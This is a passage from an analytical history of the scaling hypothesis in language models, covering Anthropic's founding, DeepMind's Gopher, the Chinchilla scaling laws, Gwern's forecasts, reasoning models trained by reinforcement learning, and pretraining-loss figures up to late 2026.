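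### Anthropic's founders

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and started Anthropic early the next year. His co-founders included Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws. In a 2023 interview published by a16z, a venture capital firm, the investor Anjney Midha recalled asking Amodei and Brown what they needed to start. Amodei said they could get by with about "$500", which Midha took to mean $500,000, but Amodei meant $500 million. Asking for that much before they had a product suggests they already planned to train very large models.

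Amodei dated his confidence in scaling to GPT-2, in 2019. He and his colleagues gave the model five English sentences with French translations, then a sixth in English, and it translated the sixth. The translation was hardly better than looking up each word in a dictionary, but Amodei saw an ability that would improve with scale where some people saw only a bad translator. GPT-3 then surprised him by writing simple Python programs. He estimated that Python made up only 0.1% to 1% of the text OpenAI had collected, and nobody had made a special effort to include it. He concluded that more code and more compute were bound to produce much better programs.

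Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that Anthropic's founders had shared a belief that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without end. They also believed that scale alone would not give a model good values, so somebody had to work on safety too. This second belief is close to LessWrong's main concern, and people from that circle helped fund the company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who began to worry about AI after reading Yudkowsky, led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. But Amodei kept his distance from the community's methods. He told a16z that the theoretically minded people who worked on AI safety separately from AI development had not been very successful.

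### DeepMind and Gopher

DeepMind changed course before outsiders could see it. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021), in *Language modelling at scale*, announced DeepMind's first very large language model, Gopher, on 8 December 2021. In the full paper, *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) date the model to December 2020, only seven months after the GPT-3 paper. They collected web pages and code for its training data in November 2020 and used a copy of Wikipedia from October.

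In October 2020, Gwern noted that no dense model since GPT-3 had passed 17 billion parameters. DeepMind was probably already preparing Gopher, which had 280 billion. In 2021, after Anthropic had raised its first funding, he still wrote that nobody at the relevant companies truly believed in scaling, though Gopher had existed for months by then. He could judge only from published models, and DeepMind took a year to publish Gopher.

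Gopher's design suggests that DeepMind was following OpenAI closely. Like GPT-3, Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens and had a context window of 2,048 tokens. It had 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-3, so training took about 1.6 times the compute, or 5,800 petaflop/s-days. In the introduction to the Gopher paper, Rae and colleagues explain that Kaplan's team and others had found power laws relating loss to model size, and that GPT-3 had delivered the gains these laws predicted.

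They also call safety a central motivation. Several proposals for supervising very capable AI depend on language. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges which is right. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants. Both require models that can follow human discussion and reasoning, which gave safety researchers a reason to want highly capable language models.

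Geoffrey Irving had proposed debate while at OpenAI, together with Paul Christiano and Amodei. He then moved to DeepMind, where he helped design Gopher and advised the project. His move is a simpler explanation than any essay for how some of OpenAI's thinking reached DeepMind. The AI safety community also influenced DeepMind's language models through him, in a way that had little to do with Gwern's argument. But DeepMind had an interest in stressing safety when it announced Gopher, and safety was not the model's only purpose. Rae and colleagues list translation, question answering and learning how strong language models can contribute to AGI among its intended uses.

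Demis Hassabis has explained why he did not take language models seriously earlier. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby interviewed him over almost three years for a history of DeepMind, and UX Magazine's *The Infinity Machine* reprints his account. DeepMind's original business plan had listed the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" among influential mistakes. Hassabis used to ask himself how much somebody would know after reading all of Wikipedia. He thought they would know quite a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass smashes, or what it feels like to pick one up. He thought a machine would have to learn such things by acting in the world, as a robot or inside a simulation.

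He now thinks he misjudged this. One reason he gives is that companies hire people to rate a chatbot's answers, and these people pass on some of what they know from experiencing the physical world. That explanation fits ChatGPT better than GPT-3, which already had many of the abilities he had doubted even though OpenAI trained it without such ratings.

Hassabis also overestimated the variety of human life. He would once have guessed that describing all possible human behaviour might take 10⁵⁰ bits, and he had expected a model trained on the internet's roughly 14 trillion words to be pathetic. Those words seem to cover most human behaviour. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Demis Hassabis*, he said that the success of scaling had surprised almost everyone, including the people who first worked on the idea.

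Gwern was therefore right that Hassabis doubted OpenAI's approach, but he described the doubt too simply. He thought DeepMind lacked conviction about scale and expected to build a mind one module at a time. By Hassabis's own account, his doubt was more about the data. Somebody can believe firmly in large networks and still think they should learn by acting, as AlphaZero did, instead of by reading. But Hassabis was explaining himself years later, and other evidence from the same book fits Gwern's description better. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history, quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer thinks DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and so fell behind for a while.

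Gwern's forecast was less accurate than his description. He expected DeepMind to continue its own programme for another decade or two, but it trained the language model Gopher within months. Despite its leaders' doubts, DeepMind put a large team and many of Google's chips into the project once OpenAI had shown that a language model worked.

### Google, Meta and the size of the next step

Other companies published models of similar size over the following year and a half:

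| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 1 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 1.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 3.0 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 1.6 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 3.1 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | 1.0 |

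(All of these are dense models. Google also trained sparse ones with more than a trillion parameters, but a sparse model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so it needs much less compute for its size.)

The PaLM team and Meta's OPT team were both responding to OpenAI's work. The PaLM team said it wanted to understand how scale affects few-shot learning, the main subject of the GPT-3 paper. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens and used about eight times GPT-3's compute. Meta's researchers said they built OPT so that people outside the big companies could study a model like GPT-3.

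*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, attributes the spread of large models to the predictability of scaling laws and to the money companies could make by building the models into products such as search engines. Anthropic's founders had discovered some of those laws, so they had reason to rate them highly, but the paper's explanation agrees with what the Gopher team wrote.

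Gwern had forecast that few organisations would change their approach to research, and the dates of these models show that he was wrong. He was closer to right about how far they would go. He had called for a next step of 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's scale, but for two years no company announced a dense model with much more than three times GPT-3's parameters. In 2021 he wrote that his essay had held up, since companies had imitated GPT-3 without going far beyond it. He also accused OpenAI of relying on its past success while it turned into a software business, and thought Anthropic was making a relaxed start. He was wrong about OpenAI, which finished training GPT-4 in August 2022.

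In 2022 Gwern revised his assessment, accepting that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved a long way towards scaling since GPT-3, and that DeepMind had done so quickly, given when it had apparently started Gopher. Meta's laboratory puzzled him because it kept buying chips and some of its best work relied on scale, yet its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, scoffed at the idea. Gwern guessed that its researchers were turning to scaling because they could not get publishable results any other way. If so, a laboratory can scale up without believing the hypothesis, and conviction matters less than his essay had claimed.

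He still saw himself in a minority, writing in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that most deep-learning researchers had no interest in scaling and that many were extremely hostile to it. The large laboratories had changed their plans before most researchers accepted the hypothesis.

### The reaction to ChatGPT

In the same essay, Gwern predicted that over the next two years the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. He expected them to use the models behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, while start-ups produced the striking applications.

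Six months later, on 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain with DeepMind under Hassabis. Gwern says the merged company's new priority, a language model to beat ChatGPT, ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single network that could chat, play games and control a robot. *Book review* quotes Hassabis telling Mallaby, five months after ChatGPT's release, "This is wartime". He added that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

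Gwern later added a note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* calling this "the most important wrong prediction". He wrote that ChatGPT had been a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into a space race, and had panicked the big companies into dropping their caution. He doesn't feel bad about the mistake, because he thinks such moments are impossible to predict. ChatGPT was a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient website, and he says nobody inside or outside OpenAI realised how popular it would be.

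Mallaby's history supports Gwern's view that the timing was partly luck. According to *Book review*, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product it had already built. But this excuses Gwern only for not foreseeing the date. He had predicted two years of caution, and he could have seen that a popular chatbot might end it without knowing when one would appear. He had himself asked in 2020 whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment.

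Gwern also underestimated how quickly spending would grow. In May 2022 he expected $10 million training runs to become increasingly ordinary. In an a16z interview the following year, Amodei put the most expensive models at about $100 million and expected several companies to train $1 billion models in 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Gwern was describing routine runs and Amodei the largest ones, but spending soon went well beyond what Gwern had described.

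In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race. An editorial note now answers "Roughly, yes", which is a little generous. GPT-3 led several companies to build similar models, mostly at a modest pace and without selling them to the public. The race began two and a half years later, when ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT-3, attracted millions of users. Andy Jones had argued on LessWrong in 2020 that a competitor's product would do more than a forum post to make executives ask why they didn't have the same thing. The reaction to ChatGPT suggests that he was right.

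### Beliefs that came before the essay

Most of the people who made the first large bets on scaling already believed in it, so an essay can't have caused their belief. Sutskever was asking for bigger computers in 2017, Amodei's group published its scaling laws in January 2020, and OpenAI had finished GPT-3 before Gwern wrote about it. Anthropic's founders brought their belief with them from OpenAI.

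DeepMind is a less certain case, because it began Gopher after Gwern published the essay in the middle of 2020. It was collecting data by the autumn, so somebody there could have read the essay and argued for a large model. But the GPT-3 paper had come out at the same time, with measurements that DeepMind's researchers could judge directly. Legg had also been forecasting AI from computing power since 2009, and DeepMind employed at least one senior researcher from OpenAI. Given these other possible causes, the order of events is only weak evidence that the essay influenced DeepMind.

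Google's researchers also had their own evidence. In 2019 they trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, and concluded that larger models generally did better. But they could believe this without believing that a large enough language model would become generally intelligent. Gwern's essay might have persuaded people of that stronger claim. Belief in it is much harder to detect in a company's decisions, because a company that only wants better translation will train a bigger model too.

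### Who read the essay and who credited it

Dwarkesh Patel made the broadest claim for Gwern's importance when he opened their 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast by saying that Gwern has "deeply influenced the people building AGI". Patel is in a good position to know, since he has interviewed Amodei, Hassabis, Legg and Sutskever and is friends with younger researchers at several laboratories. But he was introducing a guest he admires, and he did not name anyone Gwern had influenced or any decision that had changed. Gwern writes about many subjects, so Patel may not have been referring to scaling.

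The people who made the decisions have said less. When Amodei explained his confidence to a16z, he named Kurzweil as an early influence and described OpenAI's experiments, but he did not mention Gwern or LessWrong. Hassabis did not mention them either when he told Mallaby why he had changed his mind about language models. These omissions are only weak evidence, because people rarely list everything they have read when they talk to an investor or a biographer.

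Research papers are not much more informative. A machine-learning team normally cites experiments, and Gwern's essay contains none, so a team might not cite it even if it had prompted their project. Rae and colleagues have no entry for Gwern Branwen in their list of references, but they did not exclude informal sources, since they cite the researcher Jacob Buckman's personal blog for an argument about fairness. When they discuss the connection between prediction and intelligence, which is central to Gwern's argument, they refer to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing and cite a 2007 paper by Legg and Marcus Hutter.

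All this makes it unlikely that the essay was the main public justification for any laboratory's large model. Several individual researchers probably did pass it around and find it persuasive, since Gwern was well known among people interested in large language models. OpenAI had given him early access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, and many people read the poems and stories he wrote with it. Still, researchers could read and enjoy the essay without it changing their laboratory's training budget.

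### Careers that changed

The best first-hand account of the essay's influence comes from Sholto Douglas, a researcher who worked on Gemini, Google's competitor to ChatGPT. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, he says that he studied robotics and then joined the consulting firm McKinsey after the graduate programmes he wanted had turned him down. He kept doing his own research, much of it specific to robots, from about ten at night until two in the morning, and for at least six to eight hours a day at weekends.

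Then Douglas read *The Scaling Hypothesis* and became, in his words, "completely scaling-pilled". He decided that the way to solve robotics was to scale up large models that handle images as well as text. He tried to work out how to train these models on Google's TPU chips, which Google let him use free through the same programme that Connor Leahy had used for EleutherAI's early models. James Bradbury, an engineer at Google, saw his questions online. Bradbury had thought he knew everyone in the world who was asking such questions, and wanted to know who Douglas was. Google hired Douglas as an experiment, to see what an enthusiastic newcomer could do alongside some of its best engineers.

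Douglas gives the kind of evidence that Patel's general remark lacks. He names the essay, says what he was doing before he read it and describes what he did differently afterwards. His new project also led directly to the job, because his questions about scaling caught Bradbury's attention. Patel quoted the AI researcher Noam Brown as saying that people in the field considered Douglas one of the most important contributors to Gemini's success. Google's chip designers consulted him about the hardware they would need in three years. He has since moved to Anthropic.

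The essay helped send Douglas, a talented person, to Google, but the company had already decided to scale. Judging by Brown's remark, Douglas entered the field in about the second half of 2022, after Google had trained PaLM. Bradbury had already worked on Gopher's hardware efficiency, as Rae and colleagues record. Douglas might have reached the same view without the essay, because he already thought AI was one of the best ways to improve the future and was reading papers every night. By 2022 he could have found the case for scale in many of them.

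Andy Jones, who wrote LessWrong's post about the AI overhang, is probably a second, earlier case. In a reply to Gwern under that post, a user who was apparently Jones wrote that "AI anxiety" first appeared in his diary on 3 June 2020, next to a link to Gwern's May newsletter, which contained the original version of *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The GPT-3 paper had come out less than a week earlier. Jones published the overhang post in July. He then trained many small programs to play the board game Hex and measured how their skill grew with compute and board size. By December 2021 he had co-authored an Anthropic paper.

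Jones's case is less clear than Douglas's because he learned about GPT-3 and read Gwern's commentary at almost the same time. He later said he had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of GPT-3 itself. He may have learned from the newsletter why the results mattered, or he may have found it while reading about GPT-3 because the model already frightened him. Either way, he joined a company whose founders had believed in scaling before he did.

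The laboratories also hired people from the open attempt to rebuild GPT-3. Leo Gao, a co-founder of EleutherAI who led the work on the Pile, joined OpenAI, where he has published research on alignment. He and his colleagues had practical experience of training large models, which made them useful to companies that wanted to train their own. But EleutherAI's members traced their project to GPT-3 and Google's GShard, so their later jobs are evidence of what the replication work achieved, and little evidence of the essay's influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had defended GPT-3 on LessWrong, also joined OpenAI, but to work on forecasting and governance.

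These accounts probably leave out many readers, since a researcher who read Gwern as a student and later joined a laboratory has no particular reason to say so in public. They are also a biased sample, because people who read the essay and weren't influenced by it don't talk about it on podcasts. Douglas's account and Patel's general claim come from the same programme, whose host admires Gwern and is a friend of Douglas. The evidence shows that the essay changed some careers, but not how many.

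### What Gwern took from the laboratories

Ideas moved more visibly from OpenAI to Gwern than the other way. Gwern based *The Scaling Hypothesis* on OpenAI's experiments and used OpenAI's formula for his forecast. Part of his explanation for why other companies had held back came from Sutskever. He also quotes Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, on the company's program for the video game Dota. Brockman recalled that the team kept waiting for progress to stall, but it never seemed to.

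Sutskever's and Legg's views helped change Gwern's mind over the 2010s, and his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast shows that he also learned from DeepMind's experiments. Its researchers had tuned AlphaZero by training many versions of it, and found that as the networks improved, they needed less searching through possible moves. Gwern considered this a critical insight that only a laboratory with a lot of compute could have had.

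Gwern still looks to the laboratories for forecasts. When Patel asked how he was planning the next few years, he said that Anthropic's date for AGI, 2028, seemed a good starting point. He also said that unless somebody already works at a leading laboratory or has one of a few other key roles, "your influence rounds off to 0". His one exception was writing, because AI companies train their models on it, so a writer can affect what the models value. He was recommending this to people in general, and it is a different kind of influence from persuading a research manager.

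Gwern's main contribution was to collect results that were scattered across papers, explain why they might belong together and state the conclusion more boldly than the researchers had. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, for example, warned that predicting text was likely to hit limits. The essay had much less to add for insiders than for a reader like Douglas, who was outside the laboratories and did not hear what Sutskever said over lunch, but could get from Gwern a confident version of what some insiders believed.

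### Shared sources, friends and funders

Gwern and many people at the laboratories had read the same books, which makes it hard to treat them as separate camps and ask which influenced the other. Legg, Gwern and Amodei had all read Kurzweil in the 2000s. When all three later agreed that computing power was decisive, they may have been drawing on the same argument and seeing it borne out, without needing to persuade one another.

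Their social circles also overlapped. When Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Ajeya Cotra worked, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its head, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic. Christiano wrote for the readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and both he and Cotra commented on OpenAI's scaling work before it came out. In such a group, an idea can pass between a blog and a laboratory in conversation without anyone recording it, and the people involved might not remember where they first heard it.

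This makes complete independence almost impossible to prove. OpenAI's researchers ran their own experiments, but some of them had spent years among people who discussed whether computing power would bring AGI. The overlap doesn't make Gwern's influence more likely than anyone else's. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and knew its leaders well, could affect their thinking far more directly than Gwern could through an independent website.

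Yudkowsky's influence on the laboratories is better documented than Gwern's, but it concerns a different subject. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. DeepMind's founders had met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a 2010 conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. According to *Book review*, Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because so few others would have made it.

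Yudkowsky had spent years warning about superintelligent machines, and some of the people who listened decided to build one. They chose to scale up neural networks, largely because of their own experiments. Yudkowsky had argued against relying on brute computing power and thought it the most dangerous method. Altman did not say that Yudkowsky had convinced anybody to use it.

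## How the hypothesis has fared, 2022 to December 2026

By early 2022 several companies had trained language models at least as large as GPT-3. Nearly all of them had followed the advice in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were far too big for the amount of text they had trained on.

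### Chinchilla and the balance of size and data

Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In the simplest of their three analyses, they fixed the compute at nine levels and trained models of many sizes at each. Plotted against model size, the losses at each level formed a U, with the best size for that amount of compute at the bottom. The smallest models had too few parameters to learn much, and the largest used up the compute before training on enough text. All three analyses found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.4 times larger and used 1.9 times as much text, while Hoffmann's team would have multiplied both by about 3.2.

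They tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but making it a quarter the size and training it on almost five times as much text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

The team also fitted a formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

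The 1.69 is their estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is, which no model can improve on. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
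| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

DeepMind had made Gopher 60% larger than GPT-3 and gained almost nothing, because the shortage of text was costing it five times as much as the shortage of parameters. (Researchers at Epoch, a group that tracks trends in AI, found in 2024 that Hoffmann's team had made a mistake in fitting this formula. The correct constants are somewhat different, but they support the same conclusion.)

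Hoffmann's team traced the earlier error to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a training run. Kaplan's team had often measured the loss partway through a long run, when the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, by Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, later attributed most of the discrepancy to Kaplan's team leaving the table that turns tokens into numbers out of its parameter counts. In small models, that table is a large share of the total.

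Chinchilla's loss curves were as smooth as earlier ones, which supported the claim that loss falls predictably with scale. But the paper changed what developers had to scale. Under its recipe, a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute needs about 32 trillion tokens. Andy Jones had guessed 10 trillion in 2020, when he argued that text would not be a serious obstacle. Chinchilla's formula for loss also has a floor, whereas the one Gwern extrapolated in *The Scaling Hypothesis* falls towards zero.

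### Gwern's technical forecasts of May 2022

Two months after Chinchilla, Gwern made a list of forecasts for the next two years in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He has since added notes to many of them, some dated 2025. The page also links to an outside evaluation from 4 October 2024, but the grades here are Gwern's own:

| Forecast | Gwern's later note |
|---|---|
| Models will gain a lot more from writing out their reasoning and training on their own best answers | Still not exhausted in 2025 |
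| Neural networks will overtake older methods on tables of data | Largely true, though some experts deny it |
| Somebody will get around to generating music | Suno and Udio did, and were sued |
| The largest image models will resist adversarial examples, images altered to fool them | Not proven, and researchers abandoned the question |
| Models will learn continually if developers keep training them | Research supports it, but nobody uses it in practice yet |
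| Simpler networks may replace attention, the Transformer's way of comparing tokens | Still plausible, but they remain inferior |

His most important correct forecast was about reasoning. He suggested that a model could write difficult questions, answer each many times, and then train on the most common answer to each. Laboratories later made their largest gains with a related method.

Gwern left several forecasts ungraded. He expected Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, to remain the largest dense model, because Chinchilla had shown that developers should train on more text relative to model size. That forecast has held up well among models whose size is public. Meta's largest dense Llama model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters, and many developers turned to sparse models, as Gwern had thought they might. He also said progress in mathematics might be surprising, because language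 models were getting better at code and at reasoning in steps. His prediction of no major progress in self-driving cars was wrong, as Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024.

Gwern was therefore most accurate about what developers would do with language models. He was less accurate when he expected scale alone to solve a separate research problem, as with adversarial examples and continual learning. Those failures are only mild evidence against the strong scaling hypothesis, because he says that researchers moved to smaller models and never ran the decisive experiment on adversarial examples.

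### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year to found Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At a conference in December he compared training text to a fossil fuel, saying there is only one internet.

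Willison (2024) quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who accepted that scaling was hitting a wall in a very narrow sense, because larger models were gaining less on difficult tests than earlier ones had. Clark thought the broader claim was false, because developers could now also scale the compute a model uses to answer a question.

Figures that OpenAI published two years later suggest that the reports were right about its pretraining. Pachocki gives the loss of OpenAI's models on its own code, which the company keeps out of their training data. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a loss of about 0.91 nats per token. Mowshowitz notes that the figure had hardly changed by GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change may hide some of the progress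 after GPT-4.

A flat curve could mean that scaling had stopped working or that OpenAI was no longer managing to scale its models. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, considers it common knowledge that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The one clearly larger model it released in that time, GPT-4.5, did have a lower loss, 0.876. In a discussion that Lockwood took notes on in *GPT 4.5*, the team that built the model said that each whole number in the GPT series stood for 100 times more compute, which would make GPT-4.5 a tenfold step, and that the loss on test text still scaled predictably. The scaling law seems to have held, but scaling further had become expensive and technically difficult, and users got less from each step than they had from GPT-3.

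### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI had announced a different route in September 2024, with a model called o1. It writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, in which it can correct mistakes and try other approaches. OpenAI trained it to do this by reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

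The Chinese company DeepSeek published the clearest public demonstration in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its researchers applied reinforcement learning with simple automatic checks to a pretrained model, without first showing it human examples of reasoning. The model's score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew longer during training without instructions to write more.

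Scores also improved steadily with compute. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that results on mathematics contests are log-linear in the length of training, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern on many different tasks. The trend can't continue indefinitely on any one test, since scores stop at 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, October 2025) fitted S-shaped curves to reinforcement-learning runs and found that the curves for different training recipes levelled off at different heights.

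The gains barely show up in pretraining loss. Kaplan compared the two using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports his figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
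| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o, mostly because it was a larger pretrained model. OpenAI's reasoning models gained 15 to 22 points with almost no change in loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, rose from 130 to 140.5 at the same loss.

In late 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong that the best scores on the index had started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. At first, only the scores of OpenAI's models rose faster. Anthropic's scores began rising faster in late 2025, by a similar factor, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the same one-time benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gotten earlier.

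Ivanov estimated how fast capability rises at a fixed perplexity from 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months. Their scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. Between 35% and 75% of the improvement could have come from something other than better text prediction, and he was unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

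### Whether reinforcement learning confirms the hypothesis

Amodei told Patel that he still holds the hypothesis he wrote down around 2017 and has seen little that conflicts with it. His list of seven factors already included reinforcement learning as one of the objectives that could keep scaling. He compares the field's recent work on reinforcement learning to the move from GPT-1's narrow training text to GPT-2's broad sample of the web. Reinforcement learning began with mathematics contests and has moved on to code and many other tasks, and he expects the skills to generalise as the range of tasks widens.

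Sutskever disagreed in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He said the field had been in an age of research until 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while a second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and goes on to have the better career. He thought nobody yet knew how to build a model that learns like the second student.

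Earlier that year Sutton had objected that language models learn from other people's text and not from their own experience. Patel put a version of this to Amodei, though he wasn't sure Sutton would accept his wording. Patel argued that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use Excel. If companies have to build in such skills, he suggested, they may be scaling the wrong thing.

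Amodei answered that the aim is not to teach every skill separately. He remembered giving GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, roughly as a statistician would, though it had never seen that list. He agreed that it is puzzling that models need trillions of words when people don't. He suggested that a person starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a network starts with random numbers, so pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and learning. He guessed that the puzzle doesn't matter in practice, partly because a trained model learns quickly from its prompt.

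The three men disagree less about the measurements than about what the hypothesis has to explain. Reinforcement learning supports well the version in which performance keeps improving with compute and broad data, but nothing has confirmed the version in which a large network will learn as efficiently as a person. Some evidence also supports the complaint about practice environments. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of them, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits part of that model's skill at office work to "targeted training for professional environments".

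Amodei's version has survived partly because it is broad. Its list includes data quality, a good objective and numerical stability, so few discoveries would count against it. Gwern's strong hypothesis is more open to challenge, because OpenAI's larger pretrained models of 2023 to 2025 did not by themselves produce the behaviour it predicted. The hypothesis had to be extended to include reinforcement learning, but it did not have to be replaced, because that method is old and general.

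### The loss figures of 2026

Progress in pretraining then sped up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed Pachocki's figures. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast.

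| Model | Loss in nats per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

These losses are much lower than GPT-3's because program code is more predictable than ordinary text.

The philosopher Toby Ord questioned the shape of the curve. OpenAI measured the loss on code, and its recent models train on more code, so they might have improved at code more than at other text. Ivanov's results make this less of a worry, since he measured open models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text and got much the same answer from each. Anthropic's figures also show a faster decline. Its models' loss stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, but was 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model that November. (Anthropic uses different test text, so its numbers can't be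 compared with OpenAI's.)

The user gw suggested that OpenAI's jump came from fixing its pretraining problems around March 2026, applying two years of accumulated research all at once, and then quickly scaling up with hardware it already had. This would be a small hardware overhang of the kind Jones had feared. If gw is right, the recent pace is partly due to catching up and may not last.

OpenAI's graph plots loss against dates, so it can't show whether loss still follows a scaling law. Raschka takes it as good evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but he would have liked to see the same points plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

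Models have become more capable as their loss has fallen. Pachocki says models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Models can operate a computer through long tasks and produce finished documents and spreadsheets. They also do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

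This strongly supports the claim that better prediction brings general ability, at least when reinforcement learning draws the ability out. The doubts Gwern raised in 2020, such as that models might only ever learn style and facts, no longer look serious. But it is still unclear how much ability a given drop in loss brings. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in OpenAI's capability scores when the loss began to fall faster.

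Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. The internal model's loss is 0.732, so reaching that range would take about two and a half to four months at the recent rate, or one and a half to two and a half years at the old one. His forecast is more definite than most, but he doesn't name the abilities, so Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection that such a claim can't be refuted still applies.

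### Algorithmic progress and the claim about scale alone

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that Anthropic clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning. Another LessWrong user replied that the very largest models may have used more, since the wording is only "most".

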